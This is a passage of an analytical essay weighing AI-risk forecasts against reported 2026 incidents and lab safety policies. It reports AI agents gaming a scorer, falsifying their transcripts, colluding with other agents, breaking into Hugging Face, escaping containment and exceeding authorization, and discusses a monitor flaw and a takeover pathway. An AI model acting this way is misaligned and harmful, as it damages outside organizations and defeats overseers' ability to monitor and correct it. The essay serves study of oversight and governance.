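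The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about an automated scorer, rather than to steal answers. Within hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another, though only on a small scale.

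Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* includes one exception, an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

This warning was much clearer than the speculative one Yudkowsky had expected, because the agents described what they were doing in words and kept a record of it on OpenAI's own servers. But the misconduct was less serious than he had predicted. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, and METR found no plan to take power from people.

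METR's inquiry had a narrow scope. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry therefore didn't cover the signs from May or OpenAI's own investigation and planned reforms. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR says at the top that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

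METR took no payment, but by its own estimate it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It admits that its wish not to discourage other labs from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The account of the 27 June decision comes only from OpenAI. The admission is embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe, but outsiders can't tell what else the staff knew that day.

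### How the attack ended

The attack seems to have ended for reasons other than OpenAI noticing it. METR found that activity peaked on 11 July and fell after many of the agents' runs ended early the next day. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face was also responding to the break-in, which it disclosed on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

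OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

As with nuclear close calls, it matters whether a safeguard or luck ended the danger. Hugging Face's security response was a safeguard, and so was OpenAI's alert, though it detected something else and came six days after the attack was over. The agents' runs may have ended by luck. OpenAI says that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the system was built after the attack, and OpenAI's engineers had already studied the attack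 when the company made this claim.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it did much more than in June. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible, along with models derived from it. It also moved the model's weights to restricted storage. By the table above, this is close to a miss for Yudkowsky, because the managers stopped the system. But stopping it wasn't a very hard test, because the model was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release and it had already attacked another company.

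### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped several other kinds of work during 2026, for very different lengths of time.

| Warning | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents controlled a shared service, 5 July | Cyber evaluations | About two days | The evaluations resumed with some routes closed |
| The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed with wider monitoring |
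| The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI started the run |
| A research model reached the internet, 20 September | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, without live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorization | Its release | Nearly two months | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

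OpenAI's pause did not stop all of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August while the largest run was on hold, because the company wanted evidence from them before it went ahead with the largest run. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says that run went ahead on 28 August.

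The model that escaped in September was in an environment that OpenAI had already strengthened. After July, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company had replaced the live internet with what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of the web that models could browse. The model used its access to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI had kept a few connections for tasks such as logging, and its own agents found weaknesses in almost every one when it had them attack those connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

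OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, about three weeks after training had resumed. The company therefore decided for itself that its repairs were good enough, and the public learned of the decision too late to affect it.

The biggest improvement may be in what staff do when they are unsure. In June they could let a suspicious run continue. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, they are expected to pause the activity if the most serious kind of alert goes off and the teams on call can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring requires extra computing power, about a fifth as much as the work being monitored.

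OpenAI went further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called complete safety cases, like those in aviation, an aspiration. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may check those decisions.

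These pauses count against the idea that managers will always find a reason to go on. OpenAI stopped despite close rivals, a strong commercial motive and uncertain evidence. But the repairs mostly improved containment, which doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in, and says it has strengthened its alignment training. METR wants independent researchers to check whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted two weeks and eleven days respectively.

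GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast than the research prototype, because OpenAI had planned to sell Astra. Its successor could still fit the forecast. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether the company removed the tendency to overstep or only its visible signs, particularly as Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

It is too early to score Yudkowsky's central claim on the strict criteria, because no lab has reported strong evidence that a model was secretly planning against people. His broader expectation about managers held up fairly well in June and early July, but badly from late July onwards.

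### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations, going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

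The dates suggest that a breach could stay out of public view for more than three months. OpenAI's disclosure may also have prompted Anthropic to look harder or speak sooner, though the dates don't prove it.

Anthropic didn't say that its rewritten safety policy required this partial halt. A company with a flexible policy did stop some work when it had a reason to, which supports Karnofsky's position, but only slightly, because most of Anthropic's work went on. The halt was also far from the long and costly pause that Mowshowitz said would change his mind about the company.

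### From a warning to a regime

Karnofsky's forecast depends on a demonstration that persuades people, and the best-informed observers disagree about what the Hugging Face attack demonstrated. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorized attack, but also an "outlier scenario". Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, gives a much more alarming account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing for herself rather than for METR. She says the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier.

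She means mainly that the agents had become more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to hide a lasting operation of their own inside an AI company, and she expects frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually gain control of its work. When readers asked how the agents would get from there to taking over the world, she gave an answer that depends on companies, governments and armies handing more and more work to the compromised systems. The first step is specific enough to check in early 2027, but the later ones are much more speculative.

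Amodei responded publicly on 12 September with the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Besides the commitment on outside evaluators, it proposed that companies coordinate on how fast they advance and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with the aim. By asking his own industry to slow down, Amodei did more than either forecast required at this stage.

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump described it as an accord to "self-police", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

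The accord has the basic parts of what Karnofsky described, standards and somebody to check them. Governments don't usually get that far in ten weeks. But the accord isn't binding, so it isn't yet a regime, and in November Amodei was still asking for a law. The accord might lead to one, or it might let politicians feel they have already dealt with the problem.

Independent monitoring is at a similar stage. OpenAI invited METR in and could largely set the terms of its work. One reader on LessWrong objected to the company "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't agree to it. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent,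 partly because OpenAI had shared more than a thousand complete transcripts.

It is therefore also too early to judge Karnofsky's forecast, although events have moved in the direction he hoped. People were persuaded mostly by accidents and by the labs' own leaders, whereas he had imagined researchers producing a demonstration and AIs helping with the campaign.

### Two readings of the same year

Someone who holds labs to the adequacy standard can point to failures that OpenAI could have prevented. Many of the agents shared one set of credentials. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it didn't do this for all its research runs. Two weeks before the attack, people saw agents using a message board and left them running. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the agents on a machine with no internet connection at all.

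The obvious precautions and what they require are fairly easy to identify because OpenAI adopted them afterwards. It found that it could train frontier models without live internet access and that it had the resources to monitor them. It could have taken both measures before July with about the same resources.

OpenAI has a partial defence. Agents have to be given software to do useful work, and some of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown. The escape in September also showed that cutting off internet access is harder than it sounds. These difficulties excuse some of the technical failures, but they don't excuse the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, because stopping it required no new technology.

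Someone who thinks in terms of success without dignity would point to what happened next as evidence that safeguards with large gaps had still caught something, and that people were fixing them. OpenAI told the public one day after it linked its agents to the attack. It stopped the model, let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, published a detailed account of its own mistakes and reversed the rule that had let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the attack didn't affect its customers' data. The escape in September did much less damage than the one in July.

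This reading has weak points too. Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) listed Hugging Face and four unnamed services among those hacked, but by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Many of those incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI's own review uncovered them, but the company plainly hadn't known how much its agents were doing.

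One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in their pilot review could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. If OpenAI's patches work, this again counts as correction, but the monitors that are supposed to catch the next mistake had a serious flaw themselves.

Both readings are largely right because they are answers to different questions. OpenAI's conduct before July was inadequate by any reasonable standard. Its corrections afterwards were faster and more expensive than a strict reading of Yudkowsky's forecast would suggest. He had also warned that fear doesn't suddenly make people careful and precise. OpenAI did become more careful, but not enough to prevent another escape ten weeks later.

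### What neither forecast included

Neither man's forecast included hundreds of separate agents organizing themselves. Yudkowsky described one system with a hidden plan. Karnofsky hoped that people could make it hard for AIs of about human ability to coordinate against them. OpenAI had tried to do that by isolating its agents, but they were coordinating within hours.

This is worse for Karnofsky's hopes than for Yudkowsky's, because Karnofsky was relying on AI watchdogs to report misconduct by similar systems. METR found agents that made sacrifices for a group of strangers they had just met on a message board. An agent told to look for wrongdoing might behave differently, and one agent did refuse to join the attack, so the finding doesn't rule out using AI watchdogs. But it gives researchers a good reason to test whether watchdogs side with the agents they are supposed to report.

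The agents' motive was also strange. They misunderstood how they would be marked, and did serious harm by breaking into a company to defeat a check that OpenAI had never put in place. People usually imagine a dangerous AI as either obedient or pursuing some grand aim, and these agents fit neither description. More intelligent agents might have avoided this mistake, or they might have made the break-in harder to detect.

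### Why a recoverable incident is weak evidence

Everyone involved in the Hugging Face attack could recover from it. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt its systems and locked away the model. Both men expected people to survive the mistakes of today's AI systems, so the attack gives little reason to favor one man's view over the other's.

OpenAI's investigators also had unusually good evidence. The agents left tens of thousands of messages where people could find them, because they were worried about a scoring program and hardly thought about human readers. Cotra believes the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool people. She fears there may never be another warning this clear, because later groups of agents may hide better and companies may cover up what they find. A lab's success in reconstructing the July attack is therefore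 weak evidence that it would notice agents that were hiding from it.

Recovery also depended on conditions that a takeover would remove. Hugging Face was free to investigate and publish. OpenAI's staff could still switch off the agents, delete the accounts the agents had created, and trust most of the logs. If agents controlled the monitoring system or had copied themselves somewhere the staff couldn't reach, the same people following the same procedures might achieve nothing.

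The managers also faced an easier choice than the one in Yudkowsky's forecast. By the time they stopped the research model, there was a victim, the incident was public, and they had no planned product to lose. His forecast concerns a lab that finds an ambiguous sign of deception in its most valuable model, before anyone outside has been harmed and with a rival a few weeks behind. GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to this case in 2026. OpenAI held it back, but its fault had shown up in tests and the company could replace it within two months.

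## Which standard moves people and companies to improve

The decision to leave OpenAI's agents running in June 2026 would fail almost any standard, but we can't infer from that which standard would have led the staff to stop them. A standard can be accurate and still discourage people, or give a company a reason to hide its failures. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how either standard affects AI researchers or labs. The arguments rest on testimony, mostly from people with a stake in the answer, and on studies of quite different kinds of work.

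The answer may also differ between people and companies. A researcher can lose hope and stop trying. A company doesn't lose hope as a person does, but its response can be affected by budgets, departments with other priorities, and managers who want to avoid embarrassment.

### A goal people can reach

Yudkowsky offered dignity as a goal people could still achieve when survival looked out of reach. He wrote, playfully, that anyone who earns humanity one point of dignity personally dies with a hundred. By that measure, a researcher can count a well-designed experiment as an achievement even if it barely changes the odds of survival.

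He applied the same reasoning to failure. MIRI didn't solve alignment, but he thought it would have been sadder to die wondering whether one serious attempt would have been enough.

Jeffrey Ladish accepts the strategy but dislikes the slogan. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he calls it "demotivating and depressing" because it draws attention to dying. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage, so a good player identifies the cards that could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one will turn up. Ladish likes to think about the good future he is working for, and says he has detached his "grimometer" because it wasn't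 helping him.

His evidence that the gloom does harm is thin. He was very confident that the gloom was bad for him and somewhat confident that his own slogan helped people like him, but not that the slogan would suit people in general. He also mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of every plan had hurt their motivation. The harm may come more from the forecast than from the word "dignity". If a plan is hopeless, a researcher who loses enthusiasm for it has learned something useful.

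Several readers thought Ladish's slogan had a worse problem. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows humanity's outs, so someone who bets everything on one may ruin other outs without noticing. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to their own outs and getting in each other's way. Another pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few badly mistaken people could outweigh many helpful ones. If 99 people each raised the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points and one person lowered it by two points, the group would have lowered it by about one point overall.

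Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. He thought a bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans.

A slogan has to motivate people and direct them to useful work. One reader suspected that people welcomed Ladish's version because it was less upsetting, not because it led them to do anything better. Yudkowsky's version gives clearer direction, because sanity is easier to judge than tiny odds. Ladish's is probably easier to live with. Someone could use both, with Ladish's to look for outs and Yudkowsky's to check that an out is sane before acting on it.

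### Small improvements and convenient beliefs

Karnofsky offers a different source of motivation by arguing that a great many ordinary jobs are worth doing. In *Success without dignity*, he holds that "every little bit" of alignment research, security and monitoring helps. He contrasts this with the view that all we can usefully do is buy time and back brilliant people until a miracle arrives. That view leaves little for a competent security engineer or a patient negotiator to contribute.

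He suspects that the first view is self-serving for some of the people who hold it, because it lets them avoid unpleasant work on publicity and reputation and pursue grand theories instead. He says he doesn't normally like making such accusations, but he finds it strange to believe that revolutionary thinking is the "whole game" for almost any goal, especially when many of the same people expect powerful AI soon.

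Optimism can be just as convenient, because a lab employee who believes a badly run transition might still succeed can keep a well-paid job with a clearer conscience. One reader of Karnofsky's 2026 post was astonished that people wrote such long replies without mentioning the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make. Karnofsky says he would enjoy working from the pessimistic premise at least as much, and that his estimates of his own chances of survival hardly affect his daily life. That may be true, but it is little evidence about the motives of other people who find his argument attractive.

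Believing that luck could be enough may also make people complacent. A researcher may leave the hard work to others, and a manager may decide that one more shortcut won't matter. Karnofsky anticipated this and wrote, "This is not meant to make anyone relax!" His numbers aren't reassuring either, because a chance of success just above 10 per cent leaves a chance of takeover just below 90. But he put that figure in a footnote, which fewer people will see than the slogan. A busy executive could take the slogan for reassurance as easily as TIME took Yudkowsky's for surrender.

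People can misinterpret each slogan as permission to do nothing. Ladish had an anecdote about discouraged researchers, but the evidence that talk of luck has made anyone lazy is even weaker, though complacent people may be less likely to notice and report the change.

### What a strict promise achieved

Karnofsky has better evidence about companies, because he watched one try to keep its promises. When he and METR developed the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, they wanted a forcing function, something that makes it uncomfortable for a company to put off necessary work. They reasoned that a company would be embarrassed to be caught without a safeguard it had publicly called necessary. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says the forcing function never required an ironclad commitment.

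His best example is Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, which he believes the company wouldn't have achieved without something like the policy. The main defence was a set of classifiers, AI filters that check whether users are asking for help with weapons and whether the model is giving it. Once these were built, engineers had to fit them into the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners who hosted the models ran the same filters.

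Many of these people were busy, and they disagreed about how dangerous the models were. The policy settled the argument by making the goal public and official. Anthropic also published a report on its safeguards, and Karnofsky often heard colleagues warn that they would have to explain a change in the next update. He liked this because it discouraged careless changes but still allowed sensible ones.

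Anthropic gives much the same account of its earlier policy's achievements in its February 2026 announcement. It says the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, that it put the required ones in place at reasonable cost, and that some other companies then built similar filters against biological weapons. It had also hoped that crossing a danger threshold would move rivals and governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous for that.

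These are the company's own claims, and critics think it achieved less. Mowshowitz grants only that the safeguards became "(modestly)" stronger. Habryka guessed that anyone willing to spend about ten hours could get past them, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. Other readers replied that his example concerned sarin, a chemical weapon, which the strongest protections didn't cover at the time. Someone involved in that test then reported that about 40 hours of later work had also defeated the biological filters. They told Anthropic about the flaw, and it was fixed.

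Forty hours of skilled work is an obstacle to an amateur but not to a well-funded group. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received. That effort also did not cover the contractors' platforms, where the filters were off for about eleven months, mostly while the strict policy was in force. The policy seems to have led people to work hard on the systems they were watching, but not to check whether they had missed any.

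### When the target was out of reach

The old policy had a more mixed effect on security. Karnofsky says people at Anthropic disagreed about what it required. Some thought the company had to stop even a sophisticated employee with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the policy set an easier target, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without its main new measure, a limit on how quickly data can leave its systems.

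He thinks the limit was a reasonable precaution because the file containing a model's weights is enormous and hard to steal over a slow connection. But a promise can make people work harder without making them work on the right thing, and he worries that the focus on weights took attention from many dull repairs that would have made the whole company safer.

The higher levels caused more trouble. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without slowing development so much that it would amount to a pause. The teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that models took longer to reach the thresholds, but they no longer had the urgency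 that had driven the work on jailbreaks.

Promises the company couldn't keep also misled people outside it. Habryka says people repeatedly argued to him that American labs had to beat China. When he replied that China could steal the weights, they answered that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some of them would have chosen different strategies if they had known how unlikely Anthropic was to prevent the theft.

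Karnofsky concluded that a company should set goals that are ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worthwhile as circumstances change. He wants roughly the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He expects staff who think a requirement is unreasonable to follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and eventually to resent safety work in general.

This is persuasive as advice about managing people, but what is achievable depends partly on how fast a company chooses to move. Anthropic could probably have come much closer to the higher security levels if it had been willing to fall behind. Karnofsky thinks that would have been a mistake. Someone who applies the adequacy standard can agree that Anthropic couldn't have met the target while racing and still criticize it for racing.

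### Admitting that a model is dangerous

A strict promise can also give a company a reason to avoid the finding that would trigger it. GovAI lists this among the justifications for the rewrite, and Karnofsky had himself felt pressure to avoid such a finding.

Anthropic can point to some restraint. When its tests for biological weapons risk were ambiguous in 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It also says it could have made compliance easy by loosely defining the higher levels its policy had left undefined, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. The first example is only moderately reassuring, because those safeguards turned out to be manageable, and Anthropic never had to show that it would admit to crossing a threshold when the admission would be ruinous.

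One critic told Karnofsky that if the prospect of a pause had tempted Anthropic to understate the danger, that was a reason to doubt that the company could govern itself. Removing the pause would remove the temptation, but it would also leave Anthropic free to release a dangerous model. Karnofsky answered that he meant a psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. This reflects better on the staff, but psychological pressure can still bias the judgment of honest people.

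Both sides have identified a real problem, but neither problem settles the matter. Suppose that under a strict rule, a lab admits to only 20 per cent of the dangerous models it builds, but the resulting pause removes 90 per cent of the danger each time. The rule removes 18 per cent of the danger overall. Under a flexible rule, the lab admits to 80 per cent of them, and its response removes 20 per cent of the danger each time, or 16 per cent overall. The strict rule is slightly better even though the lab usually evades it. If the flexible response removed 30 per cent each time, the flexible rule would be better, removing 24 per cent overall. The calculation leaves out the harm that false reassurance does to everyone who relies on it.

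It would be better for someone outside the company to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, and Karnofsky admits that the threshold should ideally be lower. He is cautious because a reviewer could publish an unreasonable opinion about confidential matters, which the company would find hard to answer in public, and because independent reviewers are scarce. Anthropic's employees have friends throughout the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. He said Anthropic would start regular reviews as soon as it could, without yet promising to continue them.

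### Goals a company can change

The new policy relies on a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and can revise. An obvious objection is that such goals exert little pressure, because a company in difficulty can change them. Habryka compared the old policy to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes the rules through a clause deep in its privacy policy and shares them. If that comparison is fair to a policy people thought was binding, a policy that openly allows revision seems even weaker.

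Karnofsky disputes that revision is easy, since this one took a year of hard work. He expects the new goals to motivate people somewhat, because missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training. But he doubts that threat ever made people put safety ahead of everything else, and thinks it motivated them mostly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed the goal.

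The record since then is short and mixed. Anthropic met its goal for finding jailbreaks early but postponed its work on isolated networks. Outsiders could see both results, which is an advantage over a vague promise. They can't tell whether the company would have done the same work without publishing a goal. Neither goal required it to give up a product.

A promise can be both strict and reachable, though people often frame the dispute as a choice between the two. The table sorts some of the labs' promises by whether the lab could keep them and how firmly it had committed to them.

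| | Within reach | Out of reach at current speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Filters against biological weapons under Anthropic's old policy; OpenAI's rule that staff pause a run if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | Protection against state-backed thieves, as many people understood Anthropic's old policy |
| Open to revision | Anthropic's goal of beating its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry |

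Karnofsky complains mainly about firm promises that were impossible to keep, while his best success came from a firm promise that was achievable. His experience therefore supports giving up impossible promises more strongly than it supports making achievable ones optional. He would answer that nobody can be sure in advance which promises will stay sensible, which is a good reason to keep firm promises few and simple.

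None of this does much to move a company that doesn't care. Karnofsky expects such a company to ignore a strict commitment until it becomes burdensome, then abandon it. It could also follow the new approach by publishing weak reports. He used to hope companies would compete over the wording of their policies, but now he hopes committed employees at some companies will do visibly good work and others will feel obliged to match it. GovAI counted 11 companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026, so companies do imitate each other, but copying a document is much easier than copying the work. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't.

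### Goals in other kinds of work

Research on goals in other fields can test some of these claims by analogy. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, psychologists best known for goal-setting theory, found that people generally do better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. Mento, Steel and Karren cite an earlier review in which 84 per cent of studies supported the claim that harder goals produce better performance, and about 96 per cent supported the related claim about goals that are both specific and hard. Another review found positive effects on output in 21 of 22 field studies. These figures measure how often researchers found an effect, not how large it was.

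On this evidence, Anthropic was right to replace distant ideals with dated tasks. But Locke and Latham say goals work only when people are committed to them, are able to reach them, and have no conflicting goals. A frontier lab has trouble meeting the last condition, because its staff are also trying to release better models before their rivals do. Most goal-setting experiments don't involve goals that require people to slow down the work they are paid to do.

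Research on impossible goals is closer to the dispute over Anthropic's old policy. Strategic Management Insight's *Locke and Latham’s Five-Principle Framework for Goal Setting*, a summary for managers, reports a correlation between goal difficulty and performance of 0.82 when goals were within people's ability and 0.11 when they were impossible. Squaring these figures shows that the share of the variation in performance associated with difficulty fell from about 67 per cent to about 1 per cent.

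That fits the part of Karnofsky's comparison with running five kilometres in which making an impossible goal even harder brings almost no extra effort. But a low correlation doesn't show that people with impossible goals performed worse than people with reachable ones. They may have performed just as well and stopped improving. Karnofsky's stronger claim, that out-of-reach targets made Anthropic's planning worse, still rests mainly on what he saw there.

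In their theoretical paper *The Paradox of Stretch Goals* (2011), Sim Sitkin and colleagues considered whole organizations. They define a stretch goal as one that seems impossible with an organization's current abilities and practices. They argue that such goals are most likely to help organizations that have done well recently and have spare resources, because those organizations can experiment and withstand failure. The paradox is that struggling organizations, which have the least to spare, are the most tempted to try them.

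It is hard to say which kind a frontier lab is. Anthropic has been very successful commercially and has a lot of money. But if rivals are only months behind and its researchers are competing for chips, it may have little time or computing power to spare. If so, Sitkin and colleagues' argument suggests giving a small team its own budget for a seemingly impossible security project, without making the whole company's plans depend on it. Anthropic's "moonshot" projects are an attempt at something similar.

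### Fear in other kinds of persuasion

Studies of frightening messages are relevant to Ladish's complaint. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a message designed to frighten them with those of a comparison group. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If the results are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who saw the message would score higher than someone from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time.

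Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which counts against the idea that alarming people generally makes them give up. But the messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective, and when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one. Yudkowsky's warning combines extreme danger with very little hope that any action will work, and the work he wants lasts for years. This makes it an unusual fear appeal, so the average result may not apply to it.

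Climate change is a closer match, since no individual can solve it. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Bleak information about the climate, meant to produce negative emotions, increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1 per cent. Other interventions had the largest effects on belief in climate change, which rose by 2.3 per cent, and support for climate policy, which rose by 2.6 per cent.

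Participants could also earn real trees for planting by doing a tedious task. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. So a grim message may get people to share it without getting them to do tedious work, which much of AI safety requires. But participants saw one message in one sitting, whereas alignment researchers chose their field, know it well and hear bad news every week. Those differences could make gloom affect them either less or more.

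### What to use with whom

Researchers can pick the outlook that keeps them working, as long as it doesn't change their estimates. Those who find Yudkowsky's slogan steadying have no reason to give it up, and those who find it depressing can follow Ladish or Karnofsky. The fear studies suggest pairing any warning with a task that a particular person can do. No survey has followed researchers over several years and recorded what they believed about the odds, how much they worked, what they worked on and whether they left. Without one, people will generalize from the reactions of the most vocal.

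Lab managers should mostly use Karnofsky's approach, with specific goals, dates, named people responsible and public results. They should add a few firm rules for decisions that staff can carry out immediately, such as pausing a suspicious run. They also need the adequacy standard to check what they have labelled unachievable, because a manager can make almost any precaution unachievable by refusing to slow down. Direct evidence about which standard leads to improvement would come from labs' internal records. Outsiders could compare the results of projects with published goals to those of similar projects without them, or ask independent experts to judge old threshold decisions without telling them what the company had concluded.

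Regulators have less reason to limit themselves to what one lab finds achievable, since they can change what is achievable by binding all its rivals too. Karnofsky says lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. Voluntary progress is therefore a useful starting point, but a law that went no further would let the companies set the standard. Habryka thinks people concerned about AI spent too much effort on conditional promises and evaluations, and should have made the case for slowing AI directly to policymakers. Karnofsky replies that attempts to slow AI have had little success either, while testing for dangerous abilities has changed what companies do and prepared the way for laws. New rules in California and New York won't quickly settle this disagreement, because they cover many of the same companies and mainly require disclosure.

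Both slogans are risky to use with the public. "Death with dignity" sounds like resignation, and "success without dignity" could sound like a promise that things will work out. The climate study gives some reason to expect bleak warnings about AI to spread, but people who share a warning may not act on it. Whoever issues one would do better to name a bill, a vote or a question to ask a company, and to be honest about how much that is likely to help.
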